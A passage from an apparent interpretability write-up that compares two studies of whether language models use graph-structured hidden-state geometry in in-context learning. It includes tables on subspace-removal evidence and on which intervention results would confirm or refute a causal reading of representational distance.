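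The evidence is weaker than this count suggests. In the table, the harm from removing the graph subspace barely changed, and most of the shift came from random removal becoming less harmful. The effect of random removal fell in all 15 combinations, while the effect of graph removal rose in only eight. With 16 demonstrations, graph removal did more harm than random removal in nine of the 15. Part of the shift may be due to the states becoming more robust to disturbance in general, which the comparison can't fully separate from greater use of the graph.

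The effects are also small, since a reduction of 0.106 lowers a probability by about 10%. They may understate the graph's role because the removal was incomplete. At layer 20 with 16 demonstrations, the probe's score fell only from 0.76 to 0.68.

### Whether the two studies conflict

| | Lepori and colleagues | Matsutani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main open models | Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | Qwen3, base versions |
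| Complete worked problems before the query | None, or three in one test | Up to 32 |
| Words in the worked problems | The same as in the query, in the same places | Different words or different places |
| Geometry at the walk | Present, although the models struggle | Present, with little change as accuracy rises |
| Intervention on the hidden states | None | Removal of the graph subspace |

The main results of the two studies agree. The later study's condition without demonstrations is essentially the earlier study's task, and in both the map is present when the model does badly. But the later study contradicts the broader claim that models can't use such representations at all. Whether a model uses one depends on the prompt as well as on the representation.

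Lepori and colleagues' test with three worked problems failed, which is harder to reconcile with the later gains. Three problems may be too few, or repeating the same words in the same places may keep the model from learning the general procedure. The models also differ, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

Both studies also found differences between the example pairs and the walk. In the earlier one, the graph's structure was weaker at the pairs. In the later one, the energy at the pairs fell as the number of demonstrations grew, while the energy at the walk stayed level. Attention from the final token also shifted from the pairs towards the walk. Only an energy measured at the pairs would have tracked the improvement, so whether a distance seems related to learning can depend on which tokens are measured.

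### Outcomes that support or count against a causal reading

A causal reading of a distance says that demonstrations improve the answer by moving a state closer to some target. The possible results bear on it as follows:

| Result | Bearing on the causal reading |
|---|---|
| Graded moves change the margin by about the predicted amount, reverse moves undo the change, and the controls do little | Confirms it for that model, task, layer and token |
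| Substituting the value from another query produces the answer that fits that query | Confirms it, and makes general damage an unlikely explanation |
| Moving the few-shot state back removes most of the gain from demonstrations | Confirms that the movement is necessary for the gain |
| Other tasks' directions work nearly as well | Weakens it, because the effect isn't specific |
| The answer changes only when the state leaves its normal range | Weakens it, because the model may be using an abnormal pathway |
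| Only a direction trained to change the answer works, or one direction exceeds the whole-state patch | Weakens it, because the training may have created the effect |
| The geometry is equally good when the model succeeds and when it fails | Refutes the claim that the distance is sufficient, but not that it contributes |
| Moves across the whole normal range leave the answer unchanged, although patching the whole state changes it | Refutes it at that layer and token, unless other components compensate |
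| The gain remains in full after the state moves back | Refutes the claim that the movement is necessary, with the same exception |

If changing the distance doesn't change the answer, that result is informative only if patching the whole state at the same place does. If patching the whole state has no effect either, the model may be getting the information from other tokens, as it did with the rules that Zheng and colleagues could restore only by patching the demonstrations' answer positions. The researcher should then repeat the test at those tokens before concluding that the distance doesn't affect the answer.
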